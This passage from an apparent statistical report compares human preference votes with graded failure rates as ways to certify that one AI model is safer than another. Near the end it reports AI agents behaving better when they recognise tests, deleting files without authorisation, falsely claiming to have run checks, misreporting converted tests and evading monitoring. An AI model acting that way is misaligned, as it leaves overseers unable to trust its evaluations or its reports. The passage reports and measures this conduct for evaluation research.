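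A new safety filter could matter much more. Suppose B refuses 5% of the requests in a slice during the first half of the voting and 25% during the second. If voters penalize refusals as they did on flagged prompts in Pasch's data, B would score about 6 points below an otherwise equal model in the first half and 29 below in the second. The combined votes would put it 17 points below, which describes neither version. The standard error does not reflect this change, so the analyst should split the votes at every known change.

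Unknown changes are harder to find. One check is to fit the first and second halves of the votes separately and compare the rating gaps. For the hypothetical slice, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 120 points, twice that of the full estimate, so only a very large change would show up.

### Biases that remain in large samples

If voters share a habit that favors one model, more votes narrow the interval around the wrong value. A 10-point bias hardly affects a 95% interval when the standard error is 60 points. With the same bias, the interval contains the true gap 85% of the time with 1,000 independent direct votes and 47% of the time with 5,000. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, intervals from a fit that ignored the judges' biases contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000, even though they allowed for shared prompts.

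**Position.** To correct for the two biases it found in May 2026, towards the left-hand model and towards the organization behind the earlier turns, Arena sets the log-odds that the left-hand model i beats j to, in outline,

s_i − s_j + β_left + β_org (o_i − o_j),

where o is 1 if the model comes from that organization and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates both β terms from the votes. Arena's announcement doesn't give their sizes.

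If A appears on the left in 60% of its battles with an equally good B, and voters choose the left side 55% of the time, A gains 7 points. Showing each model equally often on both sides removes this advantage, but the bias still shrinks small gaps between models. Liu and colleagues prove that it multiplies these gaps by about 1 − D², where D is the chance of choosing the left answer minus the chance of choosing the right one when both are equally good. At the 55% rate above, D is 0.1 and the gaps shrink by only 1%.

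Position bias can be severe in AI judges. Liu and colleagues reanalyzed 65,208 judgments by AI models. One model chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when it saw the same pair of answers in both orders. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time would shrink a 25-point lead to about 9 points. In tests on separate prompts, the measured shrinkage closely matched the formula behind this estimate for the 15 judges where the researchers could calculate it. Correcting for position also changed the top model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, from Claude v1 to GPT-4, in agreement with human votes.

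Position affects close choices most. A bias that turns an even vote into 55–45 turns a 90–10 vote into only 92–8. The bias should therefore matter little when one model refuses and the other helps, but it could decide a vote between two similar refusals. Arena's inserted battles have no ties, so a voter who sees two refusals must choose one or skip the vote.

A model has an advantage when it comes from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns. This resembles the Gemini result, and the advantage may be partly deserved if such models continue each other's work better. Companies also often give their models similar rules about refusals, so a model from the same company is more likely to refuse or comply as the earlier model did. Arena's term adjusts for the average advantage over all prompts, which could differ from the advantage on harmful ones.

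Liu and colleagues show that if all the AI judges and models come from two companies, a real difference in quality can produce exactly the same votes as each judge favoring its own company's models. Adding a judge from a third company can make it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

**Style.** Zilinskas and colleagues measured how formatting, length and wording relate to votes on 116 models in the French arena. They added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit for each feature, based on the difference between the two answers. The table shows their results, converted to points, for an answer that exceeds its opponent by one standard deviation on a feature.

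| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 27 |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 18 |
| Length, all answers | +8.3% | 14 |
| Length, shorter answers | +44.6% | 64 |
| Length, longer answers | +6.3% | 11 |

The study found no sign of position bias, as the model listed first won 49.94% of the battles. But the dataset is balanced by construction, so we may learn little about the voters from this.

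Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. But the adjusted rankings didn't clearly agree better with independent tests of ability. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the correlation with the index was 0.72 before adjustment and 0.64 after, a difference that could be due to chance. Better models may write longer and clearer answers, in which case the adjustment removes some of their real advantage.

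Refusals are usually short and plain, so a style adjustment gives them credit. Suppose B refuses one request in five, and each refusal is one standard deviation below the opposing answer in both length and bold text. The adjustment adds 32 points in those battles, or about 6 points to B's score in the slice. But people mostly want the help that a refusal withholds, and the credit would be reasonable if they instead disliked the refusals for being plain. The study also estimated the style effects mainly from ordinary answers, with a median length of 691 tokens (word fragments).

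The full adjustment also leaves out answers below 50 tokens because they are too short for its measure of vocabulary. Applying it to a safety slice could remove many one-line refusals, along with the losses they caused. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings together. For safety, an experiment would be more useful, with people comparing a compliant answer to versions of the same refusal that differ in length and formatting.

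### Careless and dishonest votes

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes three kinds of poor vote: careless votes from people with no reason to try, arbitrary votes between answers that are hard to tell apart, and votes meant to promote a particular model. Careless votes shrink the measured gaps between models. If 10% of voters chose at random, a true lead of 25 points would appear as about 22. A single careless vote looks the same as a single arbitrary one, so the paper suggests comparing each user's overall ranking of models with other users' rankings, or asking voters to explain their choices.

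Manipulation can shift the gap between two models in either direction, and a ranking based on a small slice of the votes is easier to change than the full leaderboard. Researchers have shown that coordinated false votes can change arena rankings. They recommend defenses such as verified accounts, limits on how fast people can vote, and automatic detection of suspicious voting.

Arena's filter for anomalous voters should catch some careless and dishonest votes, but it could also remove honest votes from a safety slice. Most voters rarely choose a refusal, so a person who consistently votes for appropriate refusals may look anomalous. An analyst with access to the unfiltered votes should fit the scores with and without the filter.

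### Leads that depend on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a fast way to find the votes that hold a ranking in place. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimate the influence of each vote separately. In the resistance calculation for the gap between A and B, every model has a voltage v. Dropping a vote between models i and j changes the gap by approximately

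−(v_i − v_j)(y − p).

A vote has a large influence if its result was surprising and its pair contributes a lot to the gap. The method sorts the votes by influence, drops those that most support the current order, and refits the scores exactly, so any change of order it reports is certain. It can still miss a fragile ranking, because several votes may matter together even if none has much influence alone.

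| Data | Votes | Dropped votes that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes swapped the rankings of two versions of GPT-4. Both votes were surprising losses to much weaker models, and GPT-5.1 judged that a typical user would have voted the other way.

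Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench does better because experts judged carefully designed questions. The size of the lead probably matters at least as much, because a ranking with two nearly equal leaders will be fragile even if its voters are good. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-ranked model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing first place took 38 dropped votes instead of two.

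This fragility differs from sampling error because Huang and colleagues remove the most damaging votes. When they dropped a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Even with ranks based on confidence intervals, removing 29 well-chosen votes changed the group of models in first place.

A lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a tiny share of the votes. If two models split N direct votes almost evenly, removing one of the leader's wins shrinks the gap by about 347/N points. A lead that only just reaches significance is 681/√N points, so removing about 1.96√N of those wins would erase it. That is 62 of 1,000 votes (6%), but only 1,960 of a million (0.2%). A bias or labeling error affecting 0.2% of a very large dataset could therefore reverse a significant result.

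In the hypothetical slice, each vote between A and a third model moves the gap by about 5 points. Dropping five of A's wins, or 0.25% of the 2,000 votes, would erase the 25-point lead. The 60-point standard error already shows that the lead is weak, but the search also gives an analyst specific votes to read. The analyst can check whether those five prompts concern harm, whether A won by giving dangerous help, and whether the same person cast several of the votes. If voter IDs are available, refitting the scores with each voter's votes removed in turn will show whether one person's votes could reverse the order.

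## Decide what the votes certify

After estimating the gap between two models and its standard error, an analyst has to decide which claim to publish. "A is above B", "A is in the top five" and "A is no worse than B" need different tests, and the same votes may support one of these claims but not the others. The threshold for supporting a claim also depends on how many orderings the analyst could have announced.

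### Arena's rank spread

Since November 2025, Arena has shown a raw rank and a rank spread beside each score. The raw rank is the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank the model could hold, given the intervals around the individual scores:

- **Best rank:** 1 plus the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- **Worst rank:** 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

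Three invented models show how the rule works.

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,520 | 1,512 to 1,528 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| C | 1,508 | 1,500 to 1,516 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1,497 | 1,489 to 1,505 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and B count as tied because both could hold rank 2, even though A's whole interval is above B's. Someone who only wants to compare A with B should use the interval for the gap between them instead of the rank spreads.

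### One pair or 1,770 pairs

The overlap rule is cautious for a single pair. Suppose the two scores have independent errors with the same standard error σ. Their 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 2 × 1.96σ = 3.92σ. The gap's standard error is √2 × σ, so the gap must exceed 2.77 of its standard errors, which happens about 0.6% of the time if the models are equal. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports a matching simulation, in which 95% intervals from identical populations failed to overlap in 0.54% of 10,000 runs. Checking whether 84% intervals overlap came closest to an ordinary 5% test.

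A leaderboard of 60 models applies the test to 1,770 pairs. If the models are all equal, each pair has a 0.56% chance of being falsely separated, so the expected number of false separations is about ten, and the chance of at least one is about 88%. Certification allows at most a 5% chance of any false ordering, so the rank spreads don't certify the orderings they imply.

Klein, Wright and Wieczorek (2020), in *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations*, prove that the same counting rule does work if the intervals have the stated probability of all containing their true values at once. Sixty independent 95% intervals all contain their true values only about 5% of the time. One remedy is to divide the 5% error rate by 60, which widens each interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side to 3.34.

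Klein and colleagues applied this correction to average commuting times in the 50 US states and Washington, DC. Alabama had the 27th-shortest commute, and its possible ranks ran from 21 to 33 at a joint confidence level of 90%.

### Thresholds that cover every pair

The Bonferroni correction can also apply directly to the gaps. Dividing 5% by 1,770 allows each pair a 0.0028% chance of a false ordering, which requires a gap of about 4.2 standard errors. The correction is valid however the errors are related, because the chance of at least one false ordering can't exceed the sum of the chances for each pair.

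The errors are in fact related, since a lucky run for A raises all 59 of its gaps. An analyst can take advantage of this by bootstrapping the largest standardized gap:

1. Resample the votes, or whole voters if people voted repeatedly, and refit the scores.
2. For every pair, subtract the original gap from the new one and divide by the gap's standard error.
3. Record the largest of the 1,770 results, ignoring signs.
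4. Repeat this a few thousand times and find the value that 95% of the recorded maximums stay below.

The analyst then certifies an ordering if its gap exceeds that many standard errors. For the evenly spread safety slice of 2,000 votes and 60 models, the threshold is about 4.1 standard errors. The table compares the rules for that slice, where a gap has a standard error of 60 points.

| Rule for declaring one model above another | Standard errors needed | Points needed | Chance of any false ordering among 60 equal models |
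|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the gap excludes zero | 1.96 | 117 | over 99% |
| 95% score intervals don't overlap | 2.77 | 165 | 88% |
| Bootstrap of the largest gap | 4.1 | 244 | 5% |
| Bonferroni over all pairs | 4.2 | 250 | under 5% |
| Bonferroni score intervals don't overlap | 4.7 | 282 | under 1% |

Thresholds of four standard errors depend on the far tails of the normal curve, where the approximation is least reliable in small samples, so it is worth repeating the earlier coverage simulation with 60 equal models to see how often the procedure certifies a difference that doesn't exist.

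### Rank confidence sets

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn confidence intervals for gaps into ranges of ranks. One example ranks five areas of the United States by how far children from poor families rise in the income distribution. Trenton's estimate is third. The gap intervals put Linton above Trenton and Albany below it but can't separate Trenton from the other two, so Trenton's rank confidence set is 2 to 4. By the same rule, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models certified above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number certified below it.

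A marginal set covers the rank of one model chosen in advance. With 60 models, it involves only the 59 gaps between that model and the others, so a Bonferroni threshold of 3.3 standard errors, or about 200 points in the safety slice, is enough. A simultaneous set covers every model's rank at once and needs the higher thresholds in the table. If the best and worst models in the slice are less than 244 points apart, the bootstrap method certifies no differences, so every simultaneous set runs from 1 to 60.

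Mogstad and colleagues can narrow these sets in steps. After certifying a first round of orderings, they recompute the threshold for the remaining comparisons and repeat until no new ordering passes. The threshold usually falls because fewer comparisons remain. In their simulations, sets based on gaps were never larger than those from Klein and colleagues' method, and were usually much smaller.

Resampling the votes and reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks fails when models are close. Chance spreads the original scores of equal models apart, and the resamples start from that spread, so the models can appear to have a definite order. Mogstad and colleagues prove that, among tied models, the coverage of such intervals falls towards zero as the number of models grows.

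*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) also starts from the gaps, for data in which people pick a favorite from several options. The R package *csranks* (2024) does too, and it computes both marginal and simultaneous confidence sets for ranks.

Real rank sets can be very wide. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* cites an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's math leaderboard in which the top model's set ran from 1 to 29, so that model could plausibly have been 29th. The sets for the top five models contained 27 ranks on average. The math category is much larger than most safety slices would be.

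In the same paper's ten-model simulation, fitting to human votes alone recovered the true order in only 29% of runs. More limited claims did better. In 66% of runs, the votes certified that one weak model, Yi-6B, was among the bottom three. Such a claim could be more useful for safety than an exact rank, because a buyer may mainly want to avoid the worst models.

Readers also need to know which kind of set they are reading. Avelar Menendez and colleagues publish 95% marginal sets for ten models in each of ten prompt categories. Of these 100 sets, up to five would miss the true rank on average. On prompts tagged for specificity, Grok-4's set contains only first place. That is good evidence for a reader who had already planned to check Grok-4 on specificity, but weaker evidence for one who searched the tables for the most impressive result.

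### Three claims about A and B

Comparing two models requires only the interval for the gap between their scores. Suppose a study collects 1,000 direct votes on A and B, so the standard error of the gap is 11 points, and the developer cares about differences of 10 points or more. In the table, "safer" means scoring higher in a comparison designed to measure safety.

| Claim | Lower limit of the gap must exceed | Smallest estimated lead that passes |
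|---|---|---|
| A is safer than B | 0 | 22 points |
| A is safer than B by at least 10 points | 10 | 32 points |
| A is no worse than B by more than 10 points | −10 | 12 points |

An estimated lead of 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 47, supports the first and third claims but not the second. If the developer committed beforehand to testing only whether A is ahead, a one-sided 5% test would lower the first threshold to 18 points.

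The third claim, non-inferiority, suits a developer who wants to replace B with a cheaper or faster model and needs to show that little safety is lost. But it can take a lot of data. If A and B are truly equal, 1,000 votes give only about a 15% chance of passing with a 10-point margin.

The developer should choose the margin, meaning the acceptable loss, before voting starts. The interval is valid either way, but a developer who sets the margin after seeing the result can call almost any result "no worse".

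### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equally safe

An interval that contains zero does not show that the two models are equally safe. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists inferring equality from such an interval among common errors.

If B were truly 50 points safer than A, a test at the 5% level on the safety slice would still find no significant difference about 87% of the time. Collecting fewer votes makes this result more likely, so a rule that treats it as proof of equal safety rewards developers for running small studies.

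A claim of equal safety requires both ends of the interval to fall within the chosen margin. If two models really are equal, about 3,170 direct votes give an 80% chance of showing that they are within 20 points of each other.

### Leaders, best variants and chosen categories

The tests for a single pair assume that nobody chose the claim because its result looked good. Picking the top model from a noisy ranking favors lucky models as well as good ones, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

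If all 60 models in the slice of 2,000 votes were equal, the standard error of 42 points on each score would still put the top model about 98 points above average. The first and last models would be about 196 points apart, or 3.3 standard errors of the difference. A test that treated this as a comparison planned in advance would give a p-value of about 0.001, even though the models are equal.

Choosing the best of several variants, as in the dispute over private testing on Arena, has the same effect, and so does choosing a category after seeing the results. If A and B are equal and a study collects 1,000 votes in each of eight harm categories, A's largest lead will average about 16 points. There is an 18% chance that A will have a statistically significant lead in at least one category.

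If people publish only significant results, the published leads will be exaggerated on average, even when each comparison was fixed in advance. For example, if model A's true lead is 10 points and the standard error is 11, the significant leads for A average 27 points.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the winner's curse on 14 benchmark leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first with 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points.

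Xu and colleagues measured the problem directly by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points, which a bootstrap correction reduced to 0.73. The correction resamples a smaller set of tasks, measures how much the winner of each resample exceeds its original score, and scales that excess to the full benchmark's size.

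Arena votes would need an adapted version of the correction, because Xu and colleagues assume that every model attempts every task, while each vote compares only two models. The correction can also overshoot when the true differences are about as large as the noise.

The simplest remedy is to collect fresh votes. The developer uses the first set to choose A and B, then estimates the gap only from votes collected afterwards. If a new study is impossible, the developer can split the existing votes in half and use one half for each step, though this makes the standard error about 40% larger.

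**Inference on winners** uses the original votes but corrects for having used them to pick the winner. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that an interval that treats the winner as fixed will miss the true value too often. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) gives the Bonferroni remedy, which for 60 models extends the interval 3.34 standard errors on either side of the leader's score. The same paper shows that adding some randomness to the choice allows narrower intervals, but the developer will then sometimes pick a model other than the leader.

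Data fission adds artificial noise to split the scores into two independent parts, one for choosing the leader and one for estimating its score. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* reports simulations in which data fission's intervals were narrower on average than the best widened intervals.

**A claim fixed in advance** needs no correction for selection. The developer publishes a plan that specifies the two models, the prompts, the margin, the treatment of ties and the number of votes. If the plan contains several claims, dividing the 5% error rate among them is enough.

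### How many votes a claim needs

For a planned comparison, the number of near-even direct votes needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (347 / gap)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test, and the 0.84 is the extra distance, in standard errors, that raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. The third column applies the design effect of 1.4 from the earlier example of repeat voters. The last column assumes independent votes but applies the Bonferroni threshold for all 1,770 pairs.

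| True gap | One planned claim | With repeat voters | One of 1,770 possible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 9,470 | 13,300 | 30,500 |
| 20 points | 2,370 | 3,320 | 7,630 |
| 50 points | 380 | 530 | 1,220 |
| 100 points | 95 | 130 | 305 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. The true gap is unknown before the study, so the developer should use the smallest gap that would change a decision. These numbers exclude ties. If 65% of votes were ties, as on HUMAINE's question about trust, ethics and safety, a 20-point gap would need about 6,800 votes in the second column instead of 2,370.

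A general leaderboard of 60 models needs 59 times as many votes for the same precision, so it would need about 450,000 votes on safety prompts to have an 80% chance of certifying a given 20-point gap.

### The verdict on the 25-point lead

In the hypothetical slice, A is 25 points above B. In the most favorable case for the developer, the plan named this pair in advance and the votes are independent and evenly spread. The lead is then 0.42 standard errors, and if the models were equal, A would lead by at least this much 34% of the time.

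The intervals become wider with more realistic assumptions. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Standard error | Interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, evenly spread votes | 60 | −92 to 142 |
| Five votes per voter, correlation 0.1 | 61 | −94 to 144 |
| Half the pairs shown ten times as often, then reweighted | 105 | −182 to 232 |
| Developer chose A and B after seeing all 60 scores | 105 | about −405 to 455 |

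The votes don't certify that A is above B under any of these assumptions. Even in the best case, a claim that A is no worse than B would need a margin of more than 92 points, which means accepting that B might win 63% of the votes. With the reweighting, B might win 74%.

The replacement study proposed earlier, with 1,000 direct votes on dangerous prompts and 1,000 on harmless ones, might still be too small. Testing two claims raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.24. With repeat voters, each standard error is 13 points, so each estimated lead would have to exceed 29 points.

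If A's true lead is 25 points on both kinds of prompt, the study needs about 2,570 decisive votes on each kind for an 80% chance of certifying that lead. If each person voted only once, that number would fall to about 1,840. Until someone collects those votes, the developer can report the 25-point estimate with its interval, but should not say that A is safer than B or that the two are equally safe.

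## Compare votes with direct measurement of failures

Certifying a true 25-point lead would take thousands of new votes and would still show only which model voters preferred. A developer could instead give models A and B the same dangerous prompts, have a grader mark each answer as harmful or safe, and compare the failure rates. When harmful answers are rare, this takes far less data than voting, and it also shows how often each model fails.

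### One rare failure, measured twice

Suppose A gives harmful help on 0.1% of dangerous prompts and B on 1%. When only one of two answers is harmful, voters always choose the other, and in all other cases they pick at random. Each prompt on which only B fails turns an even vote into a certain win for A, so A's win rate is

0.5 + (0.01 − 0.001)/2 = 50.45%.

A study needs about 97,000 direct votes, all on dangerous prompts, for an 80% chance of finding this 3.1-point gap significant.

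Now grade the answers instead. If the models' failures are unrelated, n prompts measure the difference between the failure rates with variance

[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n,

where p_A and p_B are the two rates. The same 80% chance then takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0109 / 0.009² ≈ 1,060 prompts,

each answered by both models. This formula relies on a normal curve, which looks doubtful when A should fail about once and B about eleven times. But an exact test on the prompts where only one model fails would succeed about 79% of the time, so the estimate holds up.

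Votes are inefficient here because the models behave alike on 99% of the prompts. Of the 97,000 votes, only about 1,070 fall on prompts where exactly one model fails, and the rest are random and add noise. If voters could answer "equally safe" and did so correctly, about 1,060 votes would be enough. A platform could therefore get most of the reduction in votes by asking about safety and allowing ties.

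One graded prompt replaces 1 / [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] votes, and this number falls quickly as failures become common.

| A fails | B fails | Votes needed | Prompts needed | Votes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 97,000 | 1,060 | 92 |
| 1% | 2% | 78,500 | 2,320 | 34 |
| 10% | 20% | 785 | 196 | 4 |
| 40% | 50% | 785 | 385 | 2 |

Each pair of answers needs two grades but only one vote. If a grade costs as much as a vote, the saving is half as large, and in the last row there is no saving.

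The example makes other assumptions that favor votes. If voters picked the safe answer only 75% of the time, the gap would halve and the study would need about 390,000 votes. If they always picked the harmful answer, perhaps because they wanted the help, B would lead by 3 points. Real voters also have preferences between two safe answers, and a slight preference for one model's style could easily outweigh a 3-point gap.

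### A score can't show that a model is safe

With these voters, the gap depends only on the difference between the failure rates. If A failed on 40.1% of dangerous prompts and B on 41%, A would still lead by 3.1 points. Someone who saw only the votes couldn't tell whether both models were fairly safe or both helped with about 40% of dangerous requests.

In principle, an analyst could set a zero point for the ratings by adding a program that refuses every request. The program never gives harmful help, so the analyst could work out each model's failure rate from the program's lead over it. But the lead over model A would be about 0.35 points, and detecting it would take nearly eight million votes. Real voters would also mark the program down for refusing, so its score would be a poor measure of harm.

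Grading does give each model its own rate, though the rate needs an upper limit. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in n trials. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

No failures in 1,060 prompts therefore rules out rates above about 0.28%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.45%.

Showing that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. A's true rate is exactly 0.1%, so it would pass this test only 5% of the time. A developer should choose a limit that a good model is likely to pass. With a limit of 0.5%, the same 3,000 prompts allow up to eight failures. A would pass more than 99% of the time, and B almost never would.

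Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high for some uses. At that rate, a model gives 1,000 harmful answers per million dangerous requests, and someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one if the attempts are independent.

### Fixed prompt sets and staged scenarios

Researchers have built public test sets for both kinds of error. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) measures harmful compliance. It covers 510 unwanted behaviors and uses a classifier to detect whether the model complied. XSTest (Röttger et al.) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about "killing" a computer process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well just by answering everything. OR-Bench has about 80,000 over-refusal prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000.

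These sets are small for measuring rare failures. If a model never fails on HarmBench's 510 behaviors, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 0.6%, and comparing A and B on 510 prompts would detect the tenfold difference only about 29% of the time. A tester can try many attacks per behavior, but answers about the same behavior are related, so 5,100 attempts on 510 behaviors provide less information than 5,100 separate requests.

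The 3/n rule also assumes that the prompts are a random sample from the population the claim is about. A hand-written set isn't a random sample of what users ask. It can still reveal failures, but a test that finds none provides little evidence about the failure rate in use.

Longer tests can reveal failures that a single question misses. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests 24 models on 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and pressure that builds over several turns. The scenarios cover six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction and oversight) and scheming. Human raters checked that the scenarios were realistic, and AI judges, which the researchers compared with people, graded the results. Each category has about 150 scenarios on average, so a model with no failures in a category could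 still fail up to 2% of the time. The test is therefore better suited to finding common weaknesses than to supporting claims about rare ones.

Public benchmarks lose value as developers train on them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that would improve a model's scores on public benchmarks for safety. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

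The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained on, to multi-turn audits and to larger models, so a better score can reflect real progress rather than gaming of the tests. Keeping some prompts private still helps, because people can't tell from a public score whether a model is safer or has only learned the test. Once every leading model scores close to perfect, the prompts can no longer be used to rank them, though they may still expose a bad one.

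A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. If B recognized 80% of the tests and never failed those, testing would measure its true failure rate of 1% as 0.2%. Anthropic (2026) studied agents that misbehave under controlled conditions and found signs of this awareness in some runs. It also cautions that simulations never perfectly replicate deployment.

Arena argues that fixed benchmarks stop working once models notice they are being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a news report on Arena's latest funding round. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. The claim is also too strong, because a failure still counts if the model recognized the test. But a model may pass a test only because it recognized it, and using prompts from real users reduces that risk.

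### When the grader is wrong

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a grader misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A's measured failure rate would be 1.1%, about eleven times its true rate, and B's would be 1.9%. The study would need about 3,600 prompts instead of 1,060. If the grader wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, the study would need about 13,900.

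People can remove most false alarms by reading every flagged answer. At the 1% error rate, 1,060 prompts would produce about 32 flags across the two models, few enough to read in an afternoon.

Missed failures are harder to find. If a reviewer reads 300 unflagged answers and finds nothing harmful, up to 1% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful, which is as large as B's total failure rate. A more efficient check is to add known harmful answers to the batch and count how many the grader catches. If the grader catches 90% of them, the 3,000-prompt test can allow only seven recorded failures instead of eight.

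An AI grader may also favor some models. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI graders prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses. That result is about preferences, and a grader with a clear rubric for harm may be less biased. Still, a model shouldn't be the only grader of its own answers, and the planted answers should come from both A and B.

### Compare the models prompt by prompt

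If A and B answer the same prompts, the analyst can pair their results. In this invented example, both models answer 1,000 prompts.

| | B fails | B is safe |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 80 | 20 |
| A is safe | 70 | 830 |

A fails on 10% of the prompts and B on 15%. The 80 prompts that defeat both models and the 830 that defeat neither say nothing about which model fails more often. Only the 70 and the 20 do, and the standard error of the difference in rates is

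√(70 + 20 − (70 − 20)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.94 percentage points.

Two separate sets of 1,000 prompts would give 1.47 points. An 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 275 prompts with the paired design and about 680 per model with the unpaired one.

Pairing helps most when the same prompts are hard for both models. It helps less when failures are very rare, because the two models seldom fail on the same prompt. Even if B fails on every prompt that A fails on, pairing only reduces the number of prompts in the first example from 1,060 to about 860.

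Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so one safe answer doesn't prove that the prompt will never produce an unsafe one. Asking several times gives a better estimate of the failure rate on that prompt, but the analyst should cluster the answers by prompt, as with repeated votes.

### What Arena now measures directly

Arena has moved part of its work away from votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, evaluates models in sessions where they use tools, such as a command line, to complete users' tasks. Arena picks the model for each session at random, so the mix of users and tasks differs between models only by chance.

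The first version used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the model fixed mistakes when corrected
- how quickly it recovered from command-line errors
- whether it called tools that don't exist

For each signal, Arena estimated how much a model's average outcome differed from that of a fixed baseline, typically an even mix of models. If a model succeeded in 62% of its sessions and the baseline in 55%, its effect on that signal would be +7 percentage points. Arena then averaged these effects across signals to get the model's "net improvement". On August 13, Claude Opus 5 ranked first of 49 models at +12.19%, based on about 1.8 million sessions (Arena, 2026).

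Net improvement is still relative, like a Bradley-Terry score, so a reader who wants to know whether an agent is reliable enough needs the absolute success and failure rates used to calculate it.

Direct counts also depend on defining failure correctly. Arena found that its command-line rules had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed errors hidden by piped commands. In October 2026 it switched to an AI judge and began counting failures per call. Its old measure of how models respond to correction gave models that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit for fixing them, while a model that got things right the first time earned none. Arena changed that rule in September.

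The scoring changed again on November 18, when Arena announced updated signal definitions and a new Agent Arena Index. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models on a scale that runs above 1,400, instead of the percentages shown on the August leaderboard. It lists four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. The leaderboard page doesn't give the formula that combines them.

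Readers used to Bradley-Terry points could misread the coding index. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it by 107 points, which would mean a 65% win rate on the vote-based scale, but the page doesn't link the new scale to win rates. Combining measures also affects the order, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first on task completion but third on the index.

The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on October 8, 2026, comes closest to a safety ranking. It is based on 90,000 real agent sessions with 27 models and covers three failures: actions the user didn't authorize, statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, but Arena reported that even frontier models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

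*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an independent study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in a similar share. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert.

If Arena's sessions are evenly spread, each model has about 3,300. For a failure that occurs in 2% of sessions, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points, so a difference of one point could usually be detected. The sessions also come from ordinary work, which gives a model few signs that it is being tested.

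But none of the three failures concerns dangerous requests. An agent could stay within its instructions, cite its sources and report honestly while helping someone plan a fraud. The Alignment Index therefore can't support the claim that A is more harmless than B, although it could support a claim about which agent is less likely to exceed its permissions. Even then, a buyer who mainly fears deleted files needs the separate rate of unauthorized actions, because good attribution may offset those actions in a combined index.

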